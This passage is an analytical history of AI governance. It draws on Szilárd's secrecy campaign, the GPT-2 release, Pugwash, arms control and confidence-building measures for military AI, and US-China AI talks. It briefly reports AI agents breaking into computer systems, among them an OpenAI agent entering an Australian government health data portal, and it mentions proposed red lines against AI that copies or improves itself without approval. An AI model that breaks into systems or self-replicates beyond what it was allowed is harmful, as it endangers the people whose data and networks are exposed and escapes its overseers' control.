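When war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans carried on. Szilárd asked the government's new uranium committee to arrange secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilárd had already begun to hold back nuclear research one paper at a time. He withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. When Fermi's measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs showed that graphite could be used in a reactor, Szilárd asked him not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied after Pegram had second thoughts and made the same request. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilárd a paper on how a reactor might produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, and agreed to delay it. Ord thinks Turner consulted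 Szilárd because Szilárd was known for his concern about secrecy.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the discovery of neptunium, the first step toward plutonium, without noticing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. The protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee shared sensitive papers with a limited number of researchers and planned to publish them later with their original dates. Szilárd had also suggested paying young physicists who withheld their work, because they had not yet established their reputations.

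Within weeks, Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. The physicists were later able to publish some of their withheld work. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement in which the Army supported releasing research that scientists had withheld during the war.

### What the secrecy achieved

Defenders of the censorship often cite the German reactor program. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe tested German graphite and concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor. German scientists therefore relied on heavy water, a rare substance from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart suggests that Fermi's figure could have led the Germans to a different approach. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940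 and the Germans do not seem to have noticed it.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, weaken the claim further. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that Bothe's graphite absorbed almost twice as many neutrons as the best American graphite. The cause was boron, which even Germany's purest commercial graphite contained. American manufacturers had access to a very pure petroleum coke, and Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Bothe was therefore right about the graphite he had. Fermi's figure would not have supplied him with purer graphite, but he might have learned from it that his sample was impure and that purer graphite was worth looking for. After the war a Siemens manager claimed that his company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940.

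For plutonium the gain was also small. According to Ord, German physicists worked out its potential in July 1940, two months after Turner.

The secrecy also revealed information to the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists realized that the United States must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. Time reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had so little nonsecret research to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. In August 1945 the American government published an official history of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, partly to mark which facts scientists could discuss. The first version included a sentence about a problem that can shut down reactors. Officials removed it from the second, but Soviet readers noticed the deletion when they compared the two versions sentence by sentence.

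Spies did far more damage than publication. In 1944 the head of the Soviet program noted that his latest batch of stolen documents ran to about 3,000 pages, and historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Espionage also made published research more useful. Soviet scientists recognized the importance of the published neptunium paper only in 1943, after spies had told them about plutonium.

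### Three judgments on Szilárd

MIRI commissioned Katja Grace's study of Szilárd to learn whether his story held lessons for advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace concluded that he probably slowed the German program "in expectation", meaning that his efforts were a good bet given what anyone could know. They may have made little difference, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

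The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the self-censorship of 1939 failed but created the first serious system for reviewing physics papers on security grounds. Physicists ran the censorship first, then journals, then a civilian government agency, and by 1943 the Army. The people who set up the early stages expected them to be temporary. The first chapter of Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) follows this path from self-censorship to government control. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of the book in Physics Today, describes the resulting system as powerful but "messy, inconsistent, and often self-defeating". Szilárd himself later complained that restrictions introduced in the fall of 1940 had kept his group at Columbia from talking properly with another group there working on uranium separation.

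Ord is the most skeptical of the three. He credits the scientists with foresight and some notable successes, but describes them as "not obviously creating good effects overall". He also draws a lesson for AI from Soviet espionage. Some people propose building more powerful AI first and working on safety just before it reaches general intelligence. But if ideas leak within two months to two years even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos, rivals will be close behind and the leader will have almost no time for that work, so safety research has to proceed alongside the work of making AI more powerful.

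Ord and Wellerstein also disagree about how much individuals mattered. Ord thinks Szilárd played the largest role in getting the American government involved, and that the science administrator Vannevar Bush helped to hold the program back. Wellerstein thinks a similar committee would have appeared without the letter that Szilárd and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt, and that Bush was probably the most important person in starting the Manhattan Project. They may be describing Bush in different years, since a British emissary won him over in 1941. But they do disagree about Szilárd, and this affects what an AI researcher can hope to achieve. One persistent person can change what a government does if Ord is right, whereas if Wellerstein is right, the main legacy of a warning may be an institution that the person who gave it can't control.

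### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing with several fluent paragraphs. It published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full one, citing the risk that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have worked, or the model may never have been very dangerous.

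Although both sides borrowed their arguments from computer security, the case resembled 1939 in several ways. OpenAI, like Szilárd, wanted to establish a habit of caution before the danger was obvious, and shared the withheld model with selected research partners. It also depended on others to hold back. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had built his own version and would release it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided against it, much as Turner had, because he did not want to undermine the first attempt at such a norm. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, chose openness, as Joliot-Curie had, and released their version.

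Critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 argued that outside researchers needed access to the model to check OpenAI's claims, look for faults and build good detectors. They also argued that withholding favored wealthy laboratories, since anyone with enough money could copy the work. Hugh Zhang, writing in *The Gradient*, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which does less harm because everybody knows that photographs can be faked. Nuclear history also provides arguments for openness. Bohr thought science had to be completely open to rise above national disputes. In their study of the years after 1945, which Hatz summarizes, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage an organization's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs.

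Szilárd wanted to hide the fact that a chain reaction was possible. Ord considers the bomb's feasibility one of the most important secrets, because governments hesitate to spend heavily on something that may not work. OpenAI, by contrast, revealed the equivalent fact on the first day of its experiment by publishing its results and method, so withholding the model could only delay imitators.

Proposals for new norms followed. In 2020, the NeurIPS conference asked researchers submitting papers to discuss the broader effects of their work. In 2021, the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits, published recommendations for responsible publication, such as considering possible harms early in a project. OpenAI stopped releasing its main models and instead sold access to them through its own servers, where it could watch for misuse. Connor Leahy, by contrast, helped found EleutherAI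 in 2020, a volunteer group that released open models.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training method, citing both safety and competition. This resembles the history Wellerstein describes, in which scientists began keeping their work secret to prevent harm, and the Army, which had its own reasons for secrecy, took over the practice in the 1940s. With AI, the company controls the secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it is for safety.

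### From Pugwash to a treaty

During the war the atomic scientists had little political influence. Bush told them not to discuss policy. Bohr persuaded Roosevelt that the United States should consider telling the Soviet Union about the bomb to avoid an arms race, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea. In July 1945 Szilárd and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had been told the full surrender terms and given a chance to accept them. The petition never reached him, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, fired many of those who had signed it. Ord thinks excluding the scientists was a big mistake, because they had thought about the bomb for much longer than the politicians had.

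After the war they could speak more freely, and some helped shape the 1946 plans for international control. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war that Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signers, including Joliot-Curie, called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. In 1957 twenty-two scientists, including Szilárd, did so in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences became a regular channel between Western and Soviet scientists, who attended as individuals rather than as government representatives.

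In 1992 the political scientist Emanuel Adler gave the best-known account of what such contacts achieved. He described the American arms controllers as an epistemic community, a network of experts with shared beliefs and recognized authority who shape policy. Around 1960 strategists and scientists in this network, including Schelling, worked out why missile defenses could make war more likely. Several members then joined or advised the Kennedy administration, where their ideas became policy. At Pugwash and smaller bilateral meetings, others explained these ideas to Soviet scientists who had access to their own leaders.

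In June 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the two countries should limit missile defenses. Kosygin could not see why protecting one's own people was wrong. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Adler saw the change as evidence that American ideas had spread.

A simpler explanation for the timing is that by 1972 the United States was building its own missile defense, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that it would be better than theirs. Adler's account still helps explain why a limit on defenses was under discussion at all, since Kosygin's first reaction was the natural one.

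### AI researchers organize

Matthijs Maas brought this argument to AI. In 2018 he challenged the belief that governments always ignore calls for restraint that conflict with their interests, and argued that small, well-organized groups of experts had helped slow the nuclear arms race. He repeated in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019) that such communities can be effective in spurring arms control.

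AI researchers had begun to follow the atomic scientists' example. Signatories of the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons pointed out that physicists had supported treaties against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. They hoped to stop autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them widely, as Szilárd had hoped to stop publication of fission research before anyone built a bomb. No treaty banning autonomous weapons has followed.

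The protest at Google in 2018 had quicker results. The company was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven analyze drone footage with AI. Thousands of employees signed a letter against the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. But other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles.

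Haydn Belfield surveyed this activism in a 2020 paper, using Adler's concept and the idea of workers' bargaining power from the study of labor disputes. He thought the AI community had succeeded because it shared a coherent culture and because companies were competing for a small number of skilled people. He expected both conditions to determine how much the community could achieve later.

The closest imitation of Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which has brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. Its conveners include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants recalled that scientists and governments had cooperated during the Cold War to avert nuclear catastrophe. They proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without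 explicit human approval. Most participants hold academic posts, so they can speak more freely than company staff, though they may know less about the newest systems.

In a July 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier", AI company employees raised concerns about the speed of AI development. Speed is harder for employees to change than Project Maven was, because an employer can cancel a contract by itself but cannot set the pace for its competitors.

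### Scientists who work for rivals

The main objection to the atomic scientists as a model is that AI researchers work for companies that compete with one another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that governments led the development of nuclear weapons while private companies drive AI. Fujimoto and Benz still want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control research, because diplomats cannot solve the technical problems alone.

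Physicists were also competing when they debated secrecy in 1939, so their situation differed less from that of AI researchers than it seems. Joliot-Curie's team worried that secrecy would lose them credit and funding, and Szilárd tried to remove that worry by proposing to record the date of each discovery. But competition gave physicists a reason to publish, whereas it gives AI companies a reason to hide their methods. A company that withholds its research today is therefore giving up less than the physicists did.

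AI researchers also have less control over their work. Joliot-Curie could decide what his laboratory published, but an AI researcher's employer usually owns the results and decides what to release. The researcher can still persuade colleagues, protest or resign. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, the project went on without him. He later became a leader of Pugwash and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it.

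Rotblat and many of his colleagues went to universities after the war, where they could combine inside knowledge with independence. That combination is rarer in AI, because the newest systems are inside companies and researchers lose touch with them soon after leaving. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Many employees also own shares in the companies they might criticize. Government scientists faced restrictions too. Groves once wanted to imprison Szilárd as a security risk, but the Secretary of War stopped him.

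AI researchers also have bargaining power that the bomb's builders lacked, because employers compete for them. They can move to a more careful company, whereas physicists at Los Alamos had no more careful bomb project to join, so companies that need scarce staff have to take researchers' views into account. But if one company gives in, the work may just go to another, as happened with Project Maven, so researchers would have to organize across companies to affect the whole industry. Their bargaining power will also shrink if AI systems learn to do more of their work.

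## Arms control and confidence-building for military AI, 2018–2022

From 2018, scholars of military AI debated which limits states might accept. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate SALT I, warned in 2019 that arms control for AI might not be possible. Other writers looked for specific uses of AI that states could restrict, and some proposed smaller steps states could take in the meantime.

### Norms and the spread of weapons

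In his 2019 article, Maas drew on the history of nuclear weapons to argue that governments can slow the spread of a weapon by building norms against it into institutions. A norm is a shared expectation about how a respectable state behaves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned one such norm into a written promise that inspectors check. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have the bomb by 1975, but nine countries have it now. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

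Other factors besides the norm also discouraged countries from building nuclear weapons. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build them, and making the explosive material is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Nobody can say how much of the restraint came from the norm. Fewer such obstacles would reinforce a norm against some military use of AI, since an army can start from commercial software. Maas acknowledged key differences between the two technologies. The nuclear case is good evidence that a useful weapon need not spread to every country that could build it, but weaker evidence about how much a norm could slow military AI.

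### Why some limits held and others collapsed

For CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Megan Lamberth looked beyond nuclear weapons and collected attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They explained the results with two factors, desirability and feasibility, and a limit has the best chance when both are high. Desirability is the weapon's military value weighed against its horribleness, which includes the suffering it causes and its danger to stability. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear line, comply with it, verify each other's compliance, and bring in every country that matters.

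States have largely given up poison gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are more horrible, because nuclear weapons give a decisive advantage. Gas has some military value, since it forces the enemy to fight in masks, but most governments think the suffering and likely retaliation outweigh it.

| Attempted limit | Outcome | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Poison gas in war | Mostly held after 1925 | "No gas" is a clear line, and armies feared a reply in kind |
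| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Collapsed in wartime | Submarines that surfaced to obey the rules exposed themselves to attack |
| Bombing of cities | Collapsed in the Second World War | The rules allowed some bombing, and the targets widened |
| Blinding lasers | Has held so far | Armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily |
| American and Soviet missiles and missile defenses | Held for about three decades | Only two countries had to agree, and the rules applied in peacetime |

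Scharre and Lamberth found that a treaty's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. They thought that armies hold back in wartime because they fear retaliation. Hitler, for example, refrained from bombing British cities until German bombers hit central London by mistake and Britain retaliated. The Nazis used gas extensively, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas. This account seems to leave less room for norms than Maas's does, but both can be right. Norms may matter most when a government is deciding whether to build a weapon, and fear of retaliation may matter most once it has one.

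The framework rules out a general ban on military AI. Nobody agrees on what counts as AI, and a pledge to keep it out of war would be like a pledge in the 1890s to fight without industry. But states banned poison gas without banning chemistry, so they might ban particular uses of AI. It is hard to know which uses to ban before anyone has fought with them. In 1899 diplomats at The Hague banned shells filled with gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth concluded that an early ban should describe a weapon's purpose, as the ban on lasers intended to blind does, because technical details change.

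### Why software defeats inspection

A treaty might allow drones that a pilot steers but ban drones that choose their own targets. The two kinds could have the same airframe, camera and warhead, and differ only in their software. Inspectors would have to examine the software, which might show them how to defeat the drone. After the inspectors left, the owner could send new software to the whole fleet overnight. Cheating on a missile treaty is much slower, because a government has to build the missiles.

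Scharre and Lamberth considered four ways around this problem. One was for inspectors to leave behind devices that report any change to the software, but then an ordinary update on the eve of a war might look like cheating. Another was to limit features that outsiders can see. States that feared swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. The INF Treaty similarly eliminated whole classes of missiles, not just those with nuclear warheads. Such a ban is easier to check, but it covers more weapons, so armies have to give up more and are less likely to want it.

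A third approach is to regulate machine behavior that rivals can observe. This could work for a robot ship but not for software inside a command center. The last approach is to control the chips that AI needs, which raises its own questions about verification.

Arms control also tends to be hardest when states need it most, because a tense rivalry destroys the trust that an agreement requires. These obstacles increased the appeal of measures that don't depend on inspecting software.

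### The hotline and the warships

A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting arms. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. To reach Kennedy sooner, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced on Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It carried text, which gave each side time to translate and think.

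The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war. The US Navy sent aircraft toward the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Kosygin, why. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, such a message makes a peaceful government less suspicious. An aggressor could send the same message, so the message helps most when the other side can check it against what the aircraft do next.

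The Incidents at Sea Agreement addressed the risk that American and Soviet warships, which followed and harassed each other, could collide and start a fight that neither government wanted. The two countries began talks in 1967 and signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It restricted dangerous maneuvers and harassment, gave ships ways to announce their movements, and set up regular meetings to discuss problems. It did not require either navy to give up ships, and it needed no inspectors because each captain could see whether the other was obeying.

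### Proposals for autonomous weapons

In a 2020 *Orbis* article, Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney asked whether confidence-building measures might suit military AI. In January 2021, Horowitz and Scharre listed options in a CNAS report, presenting them as ideas for study and giving the drawbacks of each.

An agreement on incidents with autonomous systems would reduce the risk that a clash between machines starts a war. If a robot boat fires on a patrol, the other side can't easily tell whether the boat's government ordered the attack. If the boat has lost contact with its operators, they can't call it back. One model was the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Another was prize law, which for centuries governed how warships and privateers out of reach of their governments could treat the ships they met. States could agree, for example, that an autonomous system will fire only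 if fired upon. Rivals could check compliance by watching what the system does, without seeing its code.

Machines could still break the rule against shooting first by mistake. If each of two drones misreads a harmless encounter as an attack one time in a thousand, the chance of at least one exchange of fire over a thousand encounters is about 86 percent. The agreement would therefore need a way for officers to explain an incident quickly, and Horowitz and Scharre suggested a hotline. They also warned that states drop such rules when obeying them becomes too great a disadvantage, as they did with the rules on submarine warfare in the First World War.

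**Marking autonomous systems** with lights, paint or radio signals would keep a rival from misjudging what a machine might do. Fighter pilots already tip their wings to show that they are carrying missiles. The other pilot can see the missiles, but a state could put a false label on a drone. Even an honest label might mislead, because a system can have several modes and people define "levels of autonomy" differently, and a label that people trust but misunderstand could be worse than none.

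**Shared testing standards** would reduce accidents caused by haste, because a military that believes its rivals test properly has less reason to rush its own systems into service. Nobody could verify compliance, but states could publish how they test without revealing what their weapons can do. The drawback is that effective standards would also make rivals' weapons more reliable, so each government would have to decide whether it prefers that to facing weapons that fail unpredictably.

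**Off-limits areas**, such as a demilitarized zone or an airline route, would prevent encounters between autonomous systems altogether. The places that most need such a rule are often claimed by two countries, and a government that withdrew its drones might seem to be weakening its claim. Horowitz and Scharre thought the idea would work best where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have rules for managing it.

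**Human control of nuclear launch** would prevent a malfunction from firing a weapon without a human decision. Horowitz and Scharre also proposed a ban on crewless bombers and submarines with nuclear weapons. Some governments might refuse either measure because automatic retaliation has a strategic use. A leader who fears being killed in a first strike may feel pressure to launch on an uncertain warning, and guaranteed retaliation reduces that pressure. The Soviet Union reportedly built such a system, the partly automatic Perimeter.

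Most states would pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear launch decisions only if they already meant to do so. A state would therefore lose little if a rival cheated, but the pledge might also change little. It would still reassure rivals and make it harder for a later government to automate launch decisions quietly. It would not cover the warning systems that alert leaders to an attack, where the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 began.

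### What states adopted

In February 2023, while Horowitz was working at the Pentagon, the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty states, not including China or Russia, have endorsed the revised version published that November. The declaration is not legally binding. Its endorsers say they will test systems throughout their working lives, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments are close to the principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Of the proposals, the revised version covers only the one on testing, while the first version also covered human control of nuclear weapons.

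Other bodies were also writing rules. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) described a "crowded landscape" of norms. Horowitz and Scharre had warned that a similarly large number of talks on cyber weapons had produced little of substance.

AI talks between the United States and China began badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Presidents Biden and Xi approved the talks in California in 2023. When officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to restrictions on chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

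In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement left both countries free to use AI in warning systems or to advise a commander, so it was narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Trump's officials at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. They changed their minds in the spring of 2026, after both governments were alarmed by the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems.

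In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. The Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence", while Beijing calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, analyst Paul Triolo thought one likely trigger for a notice would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He noted that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. An OpenAI agent had recently broken into an Australian government health data portal.

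By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what counted as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The channel could easily carry a message like Johnson's in 1967, but Johnson knew where his planes were going. A government may not yet know that a company's AI agent has broken into a foreign network, or why.

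Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the 2024 nuclear pledge, but "major" and "involved" are vague. The two governments did not include it in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

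### Do small measures replace limits?

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons worry that governments will sign declarations instead of treaties. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. He was still calling for a ban in November 2026, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026). Horowitz and Scharre shared some of this concern, writing that a vague code of conduct might weaken momentum for broader cooperation and that principles are unconvincing when a state's conduct contradicts them.

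Defenders of small measures can point to the Cold War, when such measures often came shortly before arms limits or alongside them. The two superpowers signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement, and SALT I the day after the agreement on incidents at sea. The inspections of military exercises agreed in Stockholm in 1986 gave the two blocs practice before the INF Treaty. But better relations may have produced both the measures and the treaties. The United States and China signed agreements on avoiding collisions at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, yet dangerous encounters between their forces continued. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, described the two countries' AI dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure, but suggested that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most their relationship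 would allow.

Small confidence-building measures can also save lives when they fail to prevent fighting. Indian and Chinese troops fought on their disputed Himalayan border in 2020 despite a series of such agreements. Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably reduced the number of deaths, because both sides generally kept their promise not to use firearms.

A confidence-building measure is more likely to displace a limit on weapons if that limit could have been enforced. Compliance with a ban on small armed drones could at least have been checked, but such a ban has become much less likely since 2022 because armies in Ukraine have come to rely on these drones. No comparable check exists for the software inside a nuclear command center, so a pledge to keep humans in control there is unlikely to have displaced a stronger agreement.

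## Government or company control of strategic technology

The AI incident channel depends on what companies tell their governments. Governments did not have this problem with nuclear weapons because they owned them. Early AI governance researchers had already looked to history to see who ends up controlling a technology that states consider decisive. Zwetsloot's 2018 reading list had a section on government and technology, separate from its readings on nuclear and other analogies. In slides for a talk, Dafoe (2019) listed a project with Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe on the American government's levers over AI companies.

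### The atomic monopoly

Companies and universities did much of the wartime work on the bomb under government contracts. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for a fee of one dollar, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. After the war, many atomic scientists lobbied against a bill that they thought would leave the military in charge. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in control.

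Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissile material and nearly all the plants that could make it. Companies could not own the fuel, so they could not run their own power reactors. Information about making bombs or fissile material was secret from the start, even if the person who discovered it had never worked for the government. The act also ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped build the first bomb and tested its own in 1952.

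By 1954 Britain and the Soviet Union were developing nuclear power, and American manufacturers wanted to enter the business. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and operate reactors under license, but they had to lease the fuel from the government until 1964. Many were afraid to build reactors until 1957, when Congress capped their liability for accidents and promised public money for damage beyond what private insurers would cover. The government kept control of the weapons, although contractors continued to run the laboratories and factories that made them.

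The government held a full monopoly only while nuclear technology had one dominant use and almost no private customers. AI has had private customers from early on. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a nuclear device.

### The Belfer report's cases

Allen and Chan studied nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber weapons and biotechnology in the Belfer report and concluded that governments have to both promote and restrain commercial activity. After the Second World War, Britain let Rolls-Royce sell jet engines to the Soviet Union, which copied them for the MiG-15 fighters that Western pilots faced in Korea.

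Allen and Chan also argued that a state's interests change as the technology changes. The United States developed biological weapons until they looked likely to become cheap and simple enough for much weaker countries to make, and President Nixon ended the offensive program in 1969. For AI, they recommended keeping the American lead, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and reducing the risk of catastrophe, none of which requires the government to own the technology.

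### Leung's model

In her doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), Jade Leung tried to use this kind of history to make predictions. She studied what she called strategic general purpose technologies, which have many uses, great economic value and serious consequences for national security. She rated seven candidates on these three properties and chose aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She left out nuclear technology because she rated it "Low" on breadth of use, though "High" on economic value and security.

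In her model, the state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from harm, companies want profit, and researchers want to do research. These aims stay the same while power shifts between the three groups.

1. **Emergence.** Researchers make the breakthroughs, and the state pays for most of the work because investors find it too uncertain.
2. **Commercialization.** Companies see a market, and private money replaces public money. The state now needs technology that it can't make itself.
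3. **Consolidation and contestation.** A few companies dominate. A shock, such as an accident or an attack, often frightens the public, and the state uses the one power that nobody else has, which is to make law. It tries above all to stop the technology from spreading abroad.

Researchers depend on other people's money throughout, and they matter less once the main task is making products.

The history was less tidy, as Leung acknowledged. The government's aims did change, but the order depended on whether a technology had defense or civilian origins. Aerospace and cryptography began as defense technologies, so security came first. Biotechnology began as a civilian technology, and the government turned to its dangers much later, mostly after the 2001 anthrax letters to politicians and journalists. The government also kept more power where it was the main customer, as in rocketry, where even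 newer companies such as SpaceX competed for NASA contracts.

The cases lead to different expectations about AI:

| Technology | Who controlled it | What would happen if AI followed the same path |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | The state owned everything important until 1954, then licensed civilian reactors and kept the weapons | Governments would take over the most dangerous systems and license the rest |
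| Aerospace | The state paid for the early research and remained the main customer | Companies would do what the government wanted because they needed its contracts |
| Biotechnology | Companies led from about 1980, and security rules tightened after 2001 | Governments would leave companies fairly free until a shock |
| Cryptography | The state tried to restrict research and exports, and companies largely defeated it | Controls on software and ideas would fail |
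| Cyber weapons | Governments, companies and criminals all had them | Nobody would have a monopoly |

Aerospace is the poorest match for AI, because government is a minor customer for large technology companies. Leung cites a finding that Pentagon contracts brought in less than 2 percent of the revenue of the most innovative American companies in 2016. Cryptography is closer, since it is also mostly software. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, pressed researchers to submit papers for review before publication and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have given the government a way to read encrypted calls. American companies still won looser export rules in the 1990s. But some little-known companies cooperated with the NSA while famous ones resisted.

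### The predictions against events

Leung's main predictions about AI were that the American government would restrict its spread with tools such as export controls, that companies would split over whether to work with the military, and that researchers would lose influence.

The US government did turn to export controls in 2022, and it applied them to chips. Leung had warned that they would work poorly on software. She had also expected limits on the movement of researchers, and in 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's military modernization.

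In 2019 Leung expected traditional defense contractors to supply the military while some well-known companies refused on principle. That split lasted only a few years. By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and the disagreement shifted to how the military could use their models. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow uses for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Leung was right that the state would press companies to serve national defense, but she was less accurate about which companies would resist.

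Leung was broadly right about researchers too, with exceptions. She pointed out that Amazon kept selling facial recognition to the police despite its employees' objections. Amazon suspended those sales in 2020, but only after nationwide protests over police violence. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had fired, and he returned within days. The employees had real power, but they didn't use it to restrain management. The model is also a loose guide here because it defines researchers as people in universities and nonprofits, while the employees who protested at Google and Amazon worked for companies.

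Companies still build the leading AI systems, as her model implies, but federal law has constrained them less than she expected. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilization, to require developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Some of the stricter rules came from states. A 2025 California law, for example, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

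On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

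The accord came within months of the break-ins by AI agents, which partly fits Leung's model, in which a shock leads to government action. But the model predicts legislation, and the accord is a promise by the companies. Unlike the 1954 act, which required a company to get permission before building a reactor, the accord has no permission requirement.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

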